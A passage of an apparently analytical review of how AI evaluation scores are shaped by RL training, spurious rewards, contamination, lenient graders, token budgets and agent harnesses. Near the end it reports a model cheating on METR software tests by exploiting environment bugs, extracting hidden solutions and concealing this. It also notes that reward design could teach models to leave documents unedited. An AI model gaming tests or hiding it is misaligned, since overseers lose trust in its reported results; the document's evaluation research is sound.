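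| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RLVR (SimpleRL) | 68.3 | 80.3 | 94.0 | 93.3 |
| OLMo, RLVR on mathematics | 12.7 | 25.3 | 74.0 | 60.7 |
| OLMo, supervised fine-tuning for reasoning | 12.7 | 62.0 | 74.0 | 82.0 |

After training with DAPO, the default score rose by 14.7 points while the ceiling fell by 13.3 points, or 40 questions. Taking 400 samples on half of the questions did not recover the loss. Some correct answers that were already rare had become rarer. If the chance of solving a question falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the chance of solving it within 200 samples falls from 87% to 18%.

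In four comparisons, with the two Qwen pairs on DART and GSM8K, the trained models correctly answered 11 to 68 questions that their base models had missed, and missed 6 to 24 that their base models had answered correctly. Every newly answered question was already reachable for the base model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because training had little room to add anything on DART, where only 12 of the 300 questions were out of reach for the 32B base model and 18 for the 7B one. How often a base model gave the right answer before training is more informative. Of the questions that a base model missed by default but got right in more than 35% of its samples, the trained model answered 85% to 92% correctly.

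Part of the improvement depended on the prompt. Li and colleagues took questions whose correct answers a base model could reach but did not give by default, and tested the trained model on them in two prompt formats. In its own format, the trained model answered 46.4% of the GSM8K questions and 28.2% of the DART questions correctly. In the base model's format, it answered 19.2% and 14.1% correctly, retaining 41.4% and 50.0% of its performance. Lyu's extractor study rescored the same outputs, but this control changes the outputs, so the drop could reflect worse reasoning under an unfamiliar prompt as well as less readable answers.

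### Whether training can raise the ceiling

According to Li and colleagues, a similar pattern appeared in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025). Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with few samples, but base models could overtake them with many. Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten questions, while the trained model always solves six and never solves the other four. With one attempt per question, the base model scores 10% on average and the trained model scores 60%. With 50 attempts per question, the base model will probably solve all ten, while the trained model will still solve six.

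Yue and colleagues argue that RLVR makes existing reasoning more likely without adding new reasoning. Li and colleagues cite several replies. The comparison between base and trained models changes with what counts as a valid answer (Wen and colleagues, 2025) and with how long training lasts (Yao and colleagues, 2025). The definition of a valid answer matters because large sets of samples also include lucky answers. If faulty steps lead to the right number in 1% of samples, the question will usually count as reachable after 200 samples.

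Cai and colleagues (2026) found that training with help from a teacher model can increase the number of questions a model gets right, even when it is allowed many samples. Li and colleagues object that the teacher's solutions may supply the missing ability, which changes the question. In their own OLMo results, supervised fine-tuning also raised the ceiling on what the model could reach. Ordinary RLVR can't reinforce a right answer that never appears, but training can also reward partial progress. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Clay and colleagues in which such rewards made learning possible where rewards for final answers failed.

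The evidence for Yue and colleagues' view is strongest for RLVR that rewards only the final answers to math problems. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning in general cannot add abilities.

### Rewards unrelated to correctness

If training mainly makes existing behaviour more frequent, it might raise scores even when the reward doesn't identify right answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before the training.

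| Responses that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching a selected wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half of all responses | 21.4 |
| Any response with something in a box | 13.8 |

The model's reasoning also changed, so the gain from rewarding boxed answers may not be only a format gain. Before training, 65% of its responses contained Python code, whose output the model predicted without running it. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with most of the rewards, including the random one, the share with code rose to about 90% or more.

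Shao and colleagues then rewarded boxed answers only in responses without Python, and accuracy no longer improved. If the original gain had come only from readable answers, it should have survived this change. The control is imperfect because barring a successful method could lower accuracy and cancel out a real gain from formatting.

Gains from random rewards are harder to explain. The training method, GRPO, samples several responses to a question, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. With random rewards, these changes should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping, a rule that limits how far an update pushes a token's probability, favours behaviour that is already common. Without clipping, they saw no reliable improvement, although some runs still improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this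 account. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, that paper finds the clipping effect too small to explain the gains and reports gains on models outside the Qwen family. In Shao and colleagues' tests, Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse with random rewards.

Changing the prompt produced similar gains without any training. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4%, but the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the Qwen model's score by 19.4 points, only 2 points less than random rewards did.

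The score of 49.4% therefore understated what the model could do with a different prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning is claimed to improve reasoning, the trained model should at least outperform the base model when the base model is given worked examples or asked to show its steps. Shao and colleagues now write in their revised abstract that such gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

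### Memorized test questions

The Qwen model's training data may also have included the test. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the model could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with unrelated rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

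Results on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, fit this explanation. Rewards for boxed answers, wrong answers and randomly chosen responses each raised the model's score on the 2024 questions by about 10 points. On the 2025 questions, written after the model's training cutoff, rewards for anything other than right answers changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. *Checking the Checkers* reports that only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark.

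But Shao and colleagues report that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which memorized answers can't easily explain. The model may have memorized some answers and also learned a method that works well on familiar kinds of problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which makes the case for contamination, found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowers the base model's accuracy. An unsuitable prompt can therefore lower the starting score, and some of the apparent gain may come from recovering from it.

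### Random rewards on newly generated problems

Mao and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems to reduce the risk of memorized answers. They tested versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 saved at different points in its training. They use "reachability" to mean how far further training can improve a model, not what a search of its present outputs can find.

Two of these versions scored 3.5%. After the same training with rewards for right answers, the best run from one reached 8.5%, while the best run from the other reached 55%. So models with equal scores can differ greatly in how much they gain from training. But because the rewards indicated which answers were right, the result doesn't show whether training brought out an existing ability or taught a new one.

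Random rewards remove that uncertainty because they carry no information about which answers are right. On a model version from the end of the main pretraining stage, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards by only 4.3. The next stage's training data included more material for specific tasks. On a version from early in that stage, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, with most of the gain coming from four of the eight runs. Across 12 versions from this later stage, the average change with random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and was above +10 for only three.

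The later version's larger gain must come partly from the model itself. Its outputs contained more right answers for the random rewards to reinforce, which could have explained the whole difference, so Mao and colleagues trained both versions on the same saved outputs with the same random rewards. On the earlier version's outputs, the later version gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. On the later version's outputs, the later version gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9.

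In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. One set of prompts kept the "Question" and "Answer" labels and an instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer after four hash signs. The other set contained only random tokens. Before training, the model scored 20.5% on real test problems. Its score rose as high as 68.5% when the training prompts included the instruction, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% at every test during training when they contained only random tokens. They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

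Memorized answers are unlikely to explain the rise, since the training prompts contained no problems and the test problems were new. Format learning is a more plausible explanation. The instruction that made the difference also said where to write the answer, and Chang and colleagues found that rewording a prompt could raise a strict score by more than 40 points without improving the arithmetic. Lenient rescoring would show how much of the rise came from formatting. Any remaining gain could come from the model working through problems more consistently. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned a better way of producing answers.

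The 68.5% is also the best of 32 runs. Choosing the best run by its test score uses the answer key, just as choosing the one right answer out of eight does. The average over all runs better measures what someone would get by training the model once.

### Adapting every model before comparing them

A trained model may outscore its base model partly because it is more familiar with the kind of test. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, try to remove this advantage by adapting every model to the test before comparing them. They first train each model by reinforcement learning on one example with a known answer, mainly to teach it the format. They then train it on the test questions without the answer key, rewarding answers that match the majority answer among its own samples.

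In published results, models derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B led their base model by an average of 27.07 points. After adaptation, the gap almost disappeared. The Llama results show that such a gap can shrink mostly because the base model's score rises. On MATH-500, a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model had a published score of 0.6%, and its trained successor scored 50.0%. After adaptation, the base model scored 40.52%, so its published score was clearly a poor measure of what it could do. Its successor scored 46.27%, which reduced the gap from 49.4 points to 5.75.

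Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But the second stage of their adaptation, which rewards the majority answer, is itself a form of reinforcement learning and teaches more than format. In Shao and colleagues' tests, rewarding the majority answer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 27.1 points, almost as much as rewarding right answers. For the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the voting stage alone also helped more than the single example alone. Adaptation may therefore give the base model much of the improvement that its successor got from RLVR. That would still suggest the ability was mostly there already, since one labelled example and the model's own answers are enough to bring it out, but it would not mean that the original gap between the two models came from format.

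Training on the test questions could also have led the models to memorize answers. To check, Wang and Heckel adapted models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, where accuracy was almost the same. The method can still fail when the majority is wrong. On a medical test with four possible diagnoses, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained by voting alone answered "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, and its accuracy was 25%.

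DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which were trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead of the base models even after the base models were adapted. This fits the higher ceiling that Li and colleagues found after supervised fine-tuning, and suggests that worked solutions from a stronger model can add ability that a base model does not develop from its own answers.

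## Right answers with wrong steps

Most of the scoring errors described so far made models look weaker than they were. An overcount makes them look stronger by giving credit for wrong work, as when two mistakes in the pencil problem cancelled out. Asking for steps makes them visible, but a program that checks only the final answer doesn't score them. The wrong steps here are the model's own, unlike the faulty examples that researchers put into prompts in 2022.

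Suppose a cyclist rides 30 km at 20 km/h and then takes a half-hour break, and the question is how long the outing takes. The ride takes an hour and a half, so the answer is 2 hours. A model might round the riding time up to 2 hours and then leave out the break. The first error adds half an hour and the second removes it, so the final answer is still correct.

Changing the numbers can expose the errors, but one change may not be enough. With a ride of 40 km, the right answer is 2.5 hours, but the faulty method gives 2. With 50 km, the ride takes 2.5 hours and the model rounds this up to 3, which is again the right answer.

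### Correct grids from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues asked for both a rule and a finished grid in each of their 480 puzzles, to check the reasoning behind the correct grids. They classed a rule as intended if it expressed the designers' concept, unintended if it fitted the example grids in some other way, and incorrect if it did not fit them. The table shows percentages at medium reasoning effort with Python tools. The third column counts intended rules whether or not the grid was right, and its text figures are calculated from the shares the paper reports.

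| Solver and form of the puzzle | Correct grids | Intended rule, any grid | Unintended rule, share of correct grids | Incorrect rule, share of correct grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 57.3 | 20.9 | 6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0 | 57.5 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4 | 46.0 | 19.7 | 7.9 |
| o3, pictures | 29.2 | 40.0 | 19.3 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, pictures | 6.9 | 14.4 | 6.1 | 33.3 |
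| Gemini 2.5 Pro, pictures | 5.8 | 23.5 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| People, pictures | 73.0 | | 3.2 | 4.1 |

When the tasks were given as text, 19% to 28% of each model's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. For people, the figure was about 7%, or 9% excluding the many rules that were missing or too unclear to classify.

The incorrect rules are the clearest overcount because they fail on the puzzle's own examples. They account for 6% to 9% of the correct text grids. Unintended rules fit the examples, but some still produce the right grid by luck. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, only two outputs were plausible, so a rule that missed the concept would give the right grid about half the time.

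The gap between the models shrinks when they are scored on rules instead of grids. When the puzzles are given as text, o3 leads Claude by about 21 points on correct grids, but the two state the intended rule about equally often. Claude often stated the intended rule and then produced a wrong grid. Formatting explains a small part of this, since accepting grids with stray brackets or commas raises Claude's accuracy from 55.0% to 59.2%. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the puzzles three times without tools, o3, Claude and Gemini got 74%, 61% and 69% of the grids right, and stated the intended rule 60%, 59% and 56% of the time.

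The undercount with pictures came partly from the models misreading images. They often got a grid's size wrong or put an object slightly out of place. Beger and colleagues found visual errors of this kind in 49% of o3's responses, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's.

More reasoning effort, like a stronger prompt, can raise a score, but much of o3's gain did not come from the intended concepts. Going from low to medium effort without tools raised its correct text grids from 328 to 370. The number with an intended rule rose only from about 237 to 253, so roughly 16 of the 42 additional correct grids reflect better use of the concepts. These are single runs, and o3's rule got the same label in all three repeated runs on only 54% of puzzles, so the split is approximate.

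A model's stated rule may also differ from the process that produced its grid. The rules matched the grids in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, so they are a reasonable guide to that process, but the match doesn't prove that the models followed them.

### Graders that already know the answer

Checking steps by hand is slow, so evaluators often use another language model to do it. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether such graders detect bad reasoning when the answer is right. They took mathematics problems with sound solutions and made 1,001 flawed versions that kept the original answer. In some, they removed a fact from the problem, so that the solution relied on an invented one. In others, they shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step or replaced the reasoning with a circular argument.

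Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3. Their instructions included examples in which shuffled steps and invented facts lost marks. Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to 16.6% of the flawed solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 21.1%, DeepSeek R1 to 46.3%, GPT-5 to 48.4% and o1 to 74.8%. The paper's headline range of 17% to 48% leaves out o1. The graders gave full marks to at most 2.6% of solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, so general leniency doesn't explain these rates. They also solved the problems themselves with at least 94.7% accuracy.

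How much this matters depends on the flaw. Most models detected the circular arguments, but all did poorly on missing steps. Qwen3-235B, an open model that Sun and colleagues tested separately, rejected all the circular arguments, 73% of solutions with invented facts, 50% of those with shuffled steps and 38% of those with a missing step. In one problem, a 60-mile bicycle trip has a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution calculates that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then states that the stops are 25 miles apart without showing the subtraction of 15 from 40. DeepSeek R1 identified the gap but gave full marks on the assumption that the student had done the subtraction mentally.

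Many teachers might do the same. In a parallel test on the easier school problems, 195 people rejected 74.5% of the flawed solutions overall but did little better than chance on those with missing steps. So some of the models' failures are better described as leniency about presentation. For an evaluator testing whether a model can solve a problem, an invented fact is a more serious fault than a subtraction that wasn't written out.

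Sun and colleagues think that graders often solve the problem first, take a matching final answer as confirmation, and then read the steps only loosely. In one case, GPT-5.4 recalculated every value in a solution with shuffled steps, found that they all matched, called the order "not ideal" and gave full marks.

The evidence for this explanation is limited because it relies on Claude Haiku 5.5's labels of the graders' reasoning, which matched human labels about three quarters of the time. For closed models, Claude Haiku 5.5 saw only summaries of the reasoning. Some graders also made mistakes without solving the problem first. For example, GPT 6 Astra went through a circular solution step by step and credited it with an equation that the solution described in words but did not contain.

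There is better evidence that the right answer itself influences the verdict. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added one to the final number. The models then rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of them. Replacing only the models' internal activity at the answer, and not the text, had a similar effect. But changing the number also made the answer wrong, and in one of the paper's examples the grader rejected the solution for its wrong answer without noticing the faulty argument. The experiment shows that a right answer makes graders more likely to accept a flawed solution, but not that they would find the flaw if the answer were missing. To test that, an evaluator could delete the final answer and ask the grader for the first step that doesn't follow.

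Models built for judging had the same weakness. Sun and colleagues tested four of them, including three that check solutions step by step. The four models rejected only 42% to 68% of the flawed solutions.

Some graders may also detect more than their verdicts suggest. GPT-oss-20B rejected 22.8% of shuffled solutions, but a simple classifier trained on its internal activity identified 84.0% of them as flawed. The gap could reflect a latent ability to judge reasoning, or the classifier could have learned to recognize unusual sentence order, which the model represents internally but doesn't treat as an error.

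*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) found large differences between models on a related task, in which each model wrote a right answer with a deliberately flawed explanation and then judged its own work. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o scored 1.00, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.33 and GPT-5 scored −0.05. A low score doesn't always mean the model missed a flaw, because it may have failed to write one.

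### Signs of careful reasoning

Graders may also be tempted to reward text that looks thoughtful. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) studied which features of a response are associated with correct answers. They collected 15,282 responses from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and used GPT-4o to label each one for features such as planning, self-correction and expressions of doubt. GPT-4o also labelled lucky guesses, which they define as correct answers with wrong reasoning.

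Reasoning models expressed doubt in 25% to 85% of their responses, depending on the test, compared with 4% to 28% for the other models. But among text-only models, responses that expressed doubt were right 13.9 percentage points less often than those that did not. Accuracy differed by only 1 point between responses that considered alternatives and those that did not.

Hard questions probably cause both doubt and errors, so Nyandwi and colleagues also compared eight responses to the same question from versions of Qwen3-4B. In this comparison, expressing doubt made almost no difference to the reasoning version's accuracy, but accuracy was 27 percentage points higher in responses where the model corrected itself. A stronger prompt that makes a model sound more careful may therefore improve accuracy very little, depending on what the model does after expressing doubt.

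Sound reasoning differed most from lucky guesses in whether the model's confidence matched the strength of its argument. In text-only responses, GPT-4o found a match in 95.9% of sound solutions and 3.4% of lucky guesses. Some of this difference comes from the labelling, because GPT-4o judged both the argument and whether the confidence matched it. GPT-4o also had the answer key, so it could have overlooked faulty steps behind right answers, as Sun and colleagues' graders did. A manual check of six reasoning behaviours agreed with 95.1% of GPT-4o's labels, but it did not cover the lucky guesses.

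A model that makes a mistake in its working but notices and corrects it deserves credit for the right answer. On MATH-500, reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8% of responses where GPT-4o found at least one fault, compared with 17.8% for other models. Nyandwi and colleagues call this recovery. However, their list of faults includes lucky guesses, which end in a right answer by definition, so these rates overcount recoveries. To tell a real recovery from a lucky guess, a grader has to check whether the final answer still depends on the fault.

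### A test that a model could pass by doing nothing

A model can sometimes earn credit without attempting the task. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on editing documents from 52 professional fields. It had no reference solutions, so it used pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back in date order in a new session. Software then compares the merged ledger with the original and counts lost or altered content as damage, ignoring differences that don't change the meaning.

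A model that returned the ledger unchanged both times would get a perfect score, so Laban and colleagues checked separately that the models had attempted the edits. They also warn that developers who train models on such scores need to design the reward carefully, or a model could learn to leave documents unedited or to attach a copy of the original so it can easily be restored.

The same check is useful when comparing prompts. Suppose an evaluator adds "take great care not to lose anything" to the instructions and the score rises. The model may be editing more carefully or editing less. The final document looks the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to examine the files from the first step to tell which.

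Two errors can cancel here as well. If the model files a train ticket under food, merging by date restores the entry to its correct place, and the software detects no damage. Checking that the model attempted the split would not catch this mistake. The score measures how well a document is preserved through editing, so someone who needs the separate files would have to test whether they are correct.

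### When a right answer is enough

For some purposes, wrong steps don't matter as long as the answer is right. A person who only wants to know how long the outing takes loses nothing if the model's errors cancel out. The case for ignoring the steps is strongest when the answer is the whole task and wrong steps rarely lead to a right answer.

A simple formula shows how much lucky answers can add. Let *s* be the share of questions that a model solves soundly, and *g* the chance that unsound work still gives the right answer:

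accuracy = s + (1 − s) × g

If a model scores 70% on four-option questions and its unsound work does no better than blind guessing, then *g*, the chance that unsound work gives the right answer, is 0.25, and the model solves only 60% of the questions soundly. If it has to write a number and *g* is 0.01, a 70% score means it solves almost 70% soundly. Memorized answers and shortcuts that suit a particular test raise *g*, sometimes far above the rate for blind guessing.

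The objection fails when someone uses the score to predict performance on another task, because *g* may be lower there. Beger and colleagues tested a small change of this kind with GPT-5.2 on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a related and harder set. These puzzles normally represent colours as digits, and many of the unintended rules in the main study relied on the digits' size or order. Replacing each digit with a symbol leaves the puzzle the same, but accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another.

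Beger and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model had become too closely fitted to the digits. The model may also have more trouble reading rows of symbols, and they did not compare its rules in the two conditions. Either way, the score with digits overestimated the score on the same puzzles in another notation by about 14 points.

Wrong steps cause a further problem in longer tasks, because later steps may use the working as well as the answer. If the cyclist sets off at 9:00 and a second question asks when the ride ended, the right answer is 10:30, but the model's working gives 11:00. Code can cause similar trouble later if it passes its tests but a project's maintainers would reject it.

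Even sound results on a short task may predict little about performance on a long one. In Laban and colleagues' test, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% after one edit and its reversal. After ten edit-and-reversal pairs, GPT-5 scored 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 scored 64.1%.

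## Agent tasks: compute budgets, harnesses and cheating

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps. At each step, the model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and the harness, which is the software around the model, carries it out and returns the result. The harness also determines how many tokens the model can use, what information it keeps from earlier steps, which tools it has and how often it can submit an answer. The wording of the prompt is only one setting alongside these.

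The settings also affect each other. Suppose a stronger prompt tells an agent repairing a program to make a plan and test the repair before submitting it. The instruction to test is useless if the agent has no tool for running code. As with single answers, the stronger prompt may lower the score under a tight token limit and raise it under a higher one, so an evaluator has to compare the prompts at several budgets before concluding that one brings out more ability than the other.

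Tools can also inflate scores in a new way, because an agent may be able to look up the answer or change the program that scores it.

### Which failures to fix

The capability elicitation guidelines from METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describe how to estimate what an agent could do with moderately better prompts, tools and training. The evaluator improves the agent on a development set of tasks and scores it on a separate test set, so that the prompt isn't chosen using the tasks that produce the final score. The evaluator then reads the failures and sorts them into three kinds.

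A spurious failure is weak evidence about an agent's ability, and a simple fix would remove it on almost any task. The agent may refuse to start, break a simple formatting rule, or submit unchecked work with plenty of tokens left. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR calls the third kind a tradeoff, because the fix helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to check less could cause errors on other tasks.

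The evaluator removes spurious failures even when they appear on the test set. The evaluator also tries seriously to fix real failures on the development set, but any that remain on the test set count against the agent. Evaluators can treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real failures. To decide whether a model's habit is spurious, METR asks whether an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct it, and whether the model repeatedly errs in the same direction.

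When a failure on the test set is spurious, METR allows the evaluator either to fix the problem and rerun the task or to count the run as a success. The second option can overcount successes. For example, an agent that refuses 20 of 100 tasks and completes half of the other 80 scores 40. Counting the refusals as successes raises the score to 60. If the refused tasks are about as hard as the rest, rerunning them without refusals would give about 50.

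METR acknowledges that its method may overestimate capability if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious. It is more concerned about missing a dangerous ability, so it forbids using reruns to lower the total score. METR describes the guidelines as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them. It suggests checking the procedure by running all of it on a password-locked model and seeing whether the score matches the model's known ability.

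The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* as a checklist for its own researchers. The protocol calls for a suitable baseline, a pilot study and precautions against test material leaking into development. It tells researchers to fix "egregious failures" and try every prompting technique that might help, including chain of thought. AISI also asks them to report negative results as well as positive ones, which helps readers see how many prompts an evaluator tried before finding the highest-scoring one.

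### Larger token budgets

A run that stops at the token limit counts as a failure even if the agent was close to finishing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured how much ability such limits hide. The researchers, most of them at AISI, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added data from two cybersecurity tests of a partly different set of models.

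Each model attempted each task in the five main benchmarks ten times, five with feedback on whether each submission was correct and five without. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended if it kept repeating itself. When the record of its work grew too long, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier parts. The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget from its usual level to the study's limit. Gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale.

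| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
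| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. Published TerminalBench evaluations allow between about 0.9 and 7.3 million tokens, and the table starts from the higher figure. In a summary of the research, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 to 10 million tokens. An evaluation at the low end of this range could therefore understate performance by much more than 1.3 points.

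The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, so each is worth 8.3 points, and because the gain varied widely between models. Newer models may also have trained on some of the problems, which are public.

Large budgets mattered most clearly in cybersecurity. On a suite of 71 narrow tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. A longer test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

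AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers estimates of the task length a model can handle. At an 80% success rate, the best current models could complete cyber tasks of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours with 50 million. The measured trend of progress among models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

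### Submissions, feedback and the HealthBench plateau

McFadyen and colleagues count an attempt as successful if any of its submissions is right, so their scores measure whether a model can reach a correct answer, even if it does not settle on it. When they counted only the first or only the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks but still rose with the token budget in much the same way. Scores did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

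Feedback on whether an answer is right gives the model further help from the answer key. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. Huang and colleagues found a similar advantage in 2023 when they used the answer key to decide when models should stop revising. Such feedback is realistic for code that comes with tests, but rarely for expert questions.

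HealthBench, which grades replies to medical conversations against criteria written by physicians, is the exception to the gains from larger budgets. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. They may have lacked medical knowledge that further reasoning could not supply. McFadyen and colleagues also suggest that limits of the grading model or an unsuitable harness may have caused the plateau, so it does not prove that the models had reached the limit of their ability.

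Resubmitting nevertheless raised one HealthBench measure by 14.2 points, with most of the gain coming within three submissions. The researchers converted the graded score here to pass or fail at the median, 0.38, so a reply that improved from 0.37 to 0.39 would count as a new success. Several short replies can also fit into 16,000 tokens. The models often followed a good reply with a worse one, so scoring only the last submission would give a lower figure.

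The effect of a token budget depends on how it is divided. Splitting the largest budget across ten attempts, and counting a success in any of them, raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse than with one long attempt. Testing those three models only with ten short attempts could have hidden ability that one long attempt revealed.

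### One model in two harnesses

Changing what a model retains can matter more than increasing its budget. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules and goals an agent has to work out by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, describes two harnesses in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

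In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness. The other results in the table come from *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW.

| Harness | Reasoning setting | Score (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Maximum | 62.7 | About $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | High | 99.9 | $18,817 |
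| Provider Adapter | None | 96.7 | |

The adapter may have drawn out ability that the Standard harness had suppressed. OpenAI had made this argument about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With the two settings, retained reasoning and compaction, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is plausible because the settings preserve the model's own work and supply no rules or solutions. In Greenblatt and colleagues' terms, using them is closer to asking a model to imitate a translator than to giving it a dictionary.

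The efficiency results also fit this reading. Where the model found a solution in both harnesses, TNW reports that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. In the Standard harness, the model may have spent many of its tokens relearning what it had already learned.

The other reading is that the harness did part of the work the benchmark was meant to test. An agent in the Standard harness has to judge which discoveries will matter later and write them down. The adapter makes that judgement much less important. TNW emphasizes that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning off than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. With reasoning off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so access to the earlier conversation probably accounts for much of the difference.

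The adapter can't explain the whole score, because Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8% in the Standard harness, which doesn't include it. If OpenAI's settings tripled Sol's score, it would still be only about 23%. This suggests that good memory was not enough to solve the games, though the comparison is rough because OpenAI's tests and ARC Prize's may differ in other ways. The widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% changes both the model and the harness.

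The right score depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The 99.9% is the better estimate of what Astra can do in a product that preserves its reasoning, while the 62.7% also reflects how well it can work from its own notes. An evaluator could measure what each feature contributes by adding retained reasoning and compaction separately, for several models. If a feature raised even weak models to nearly the same score as strong ones, the harness would account for most of the performance.

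### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run in the same harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal the cheating.

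METR normally reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR usually counts a run with cheating as a failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting the same runs as successes gave more than 270 hours, and a third treatment gave 71 hours.

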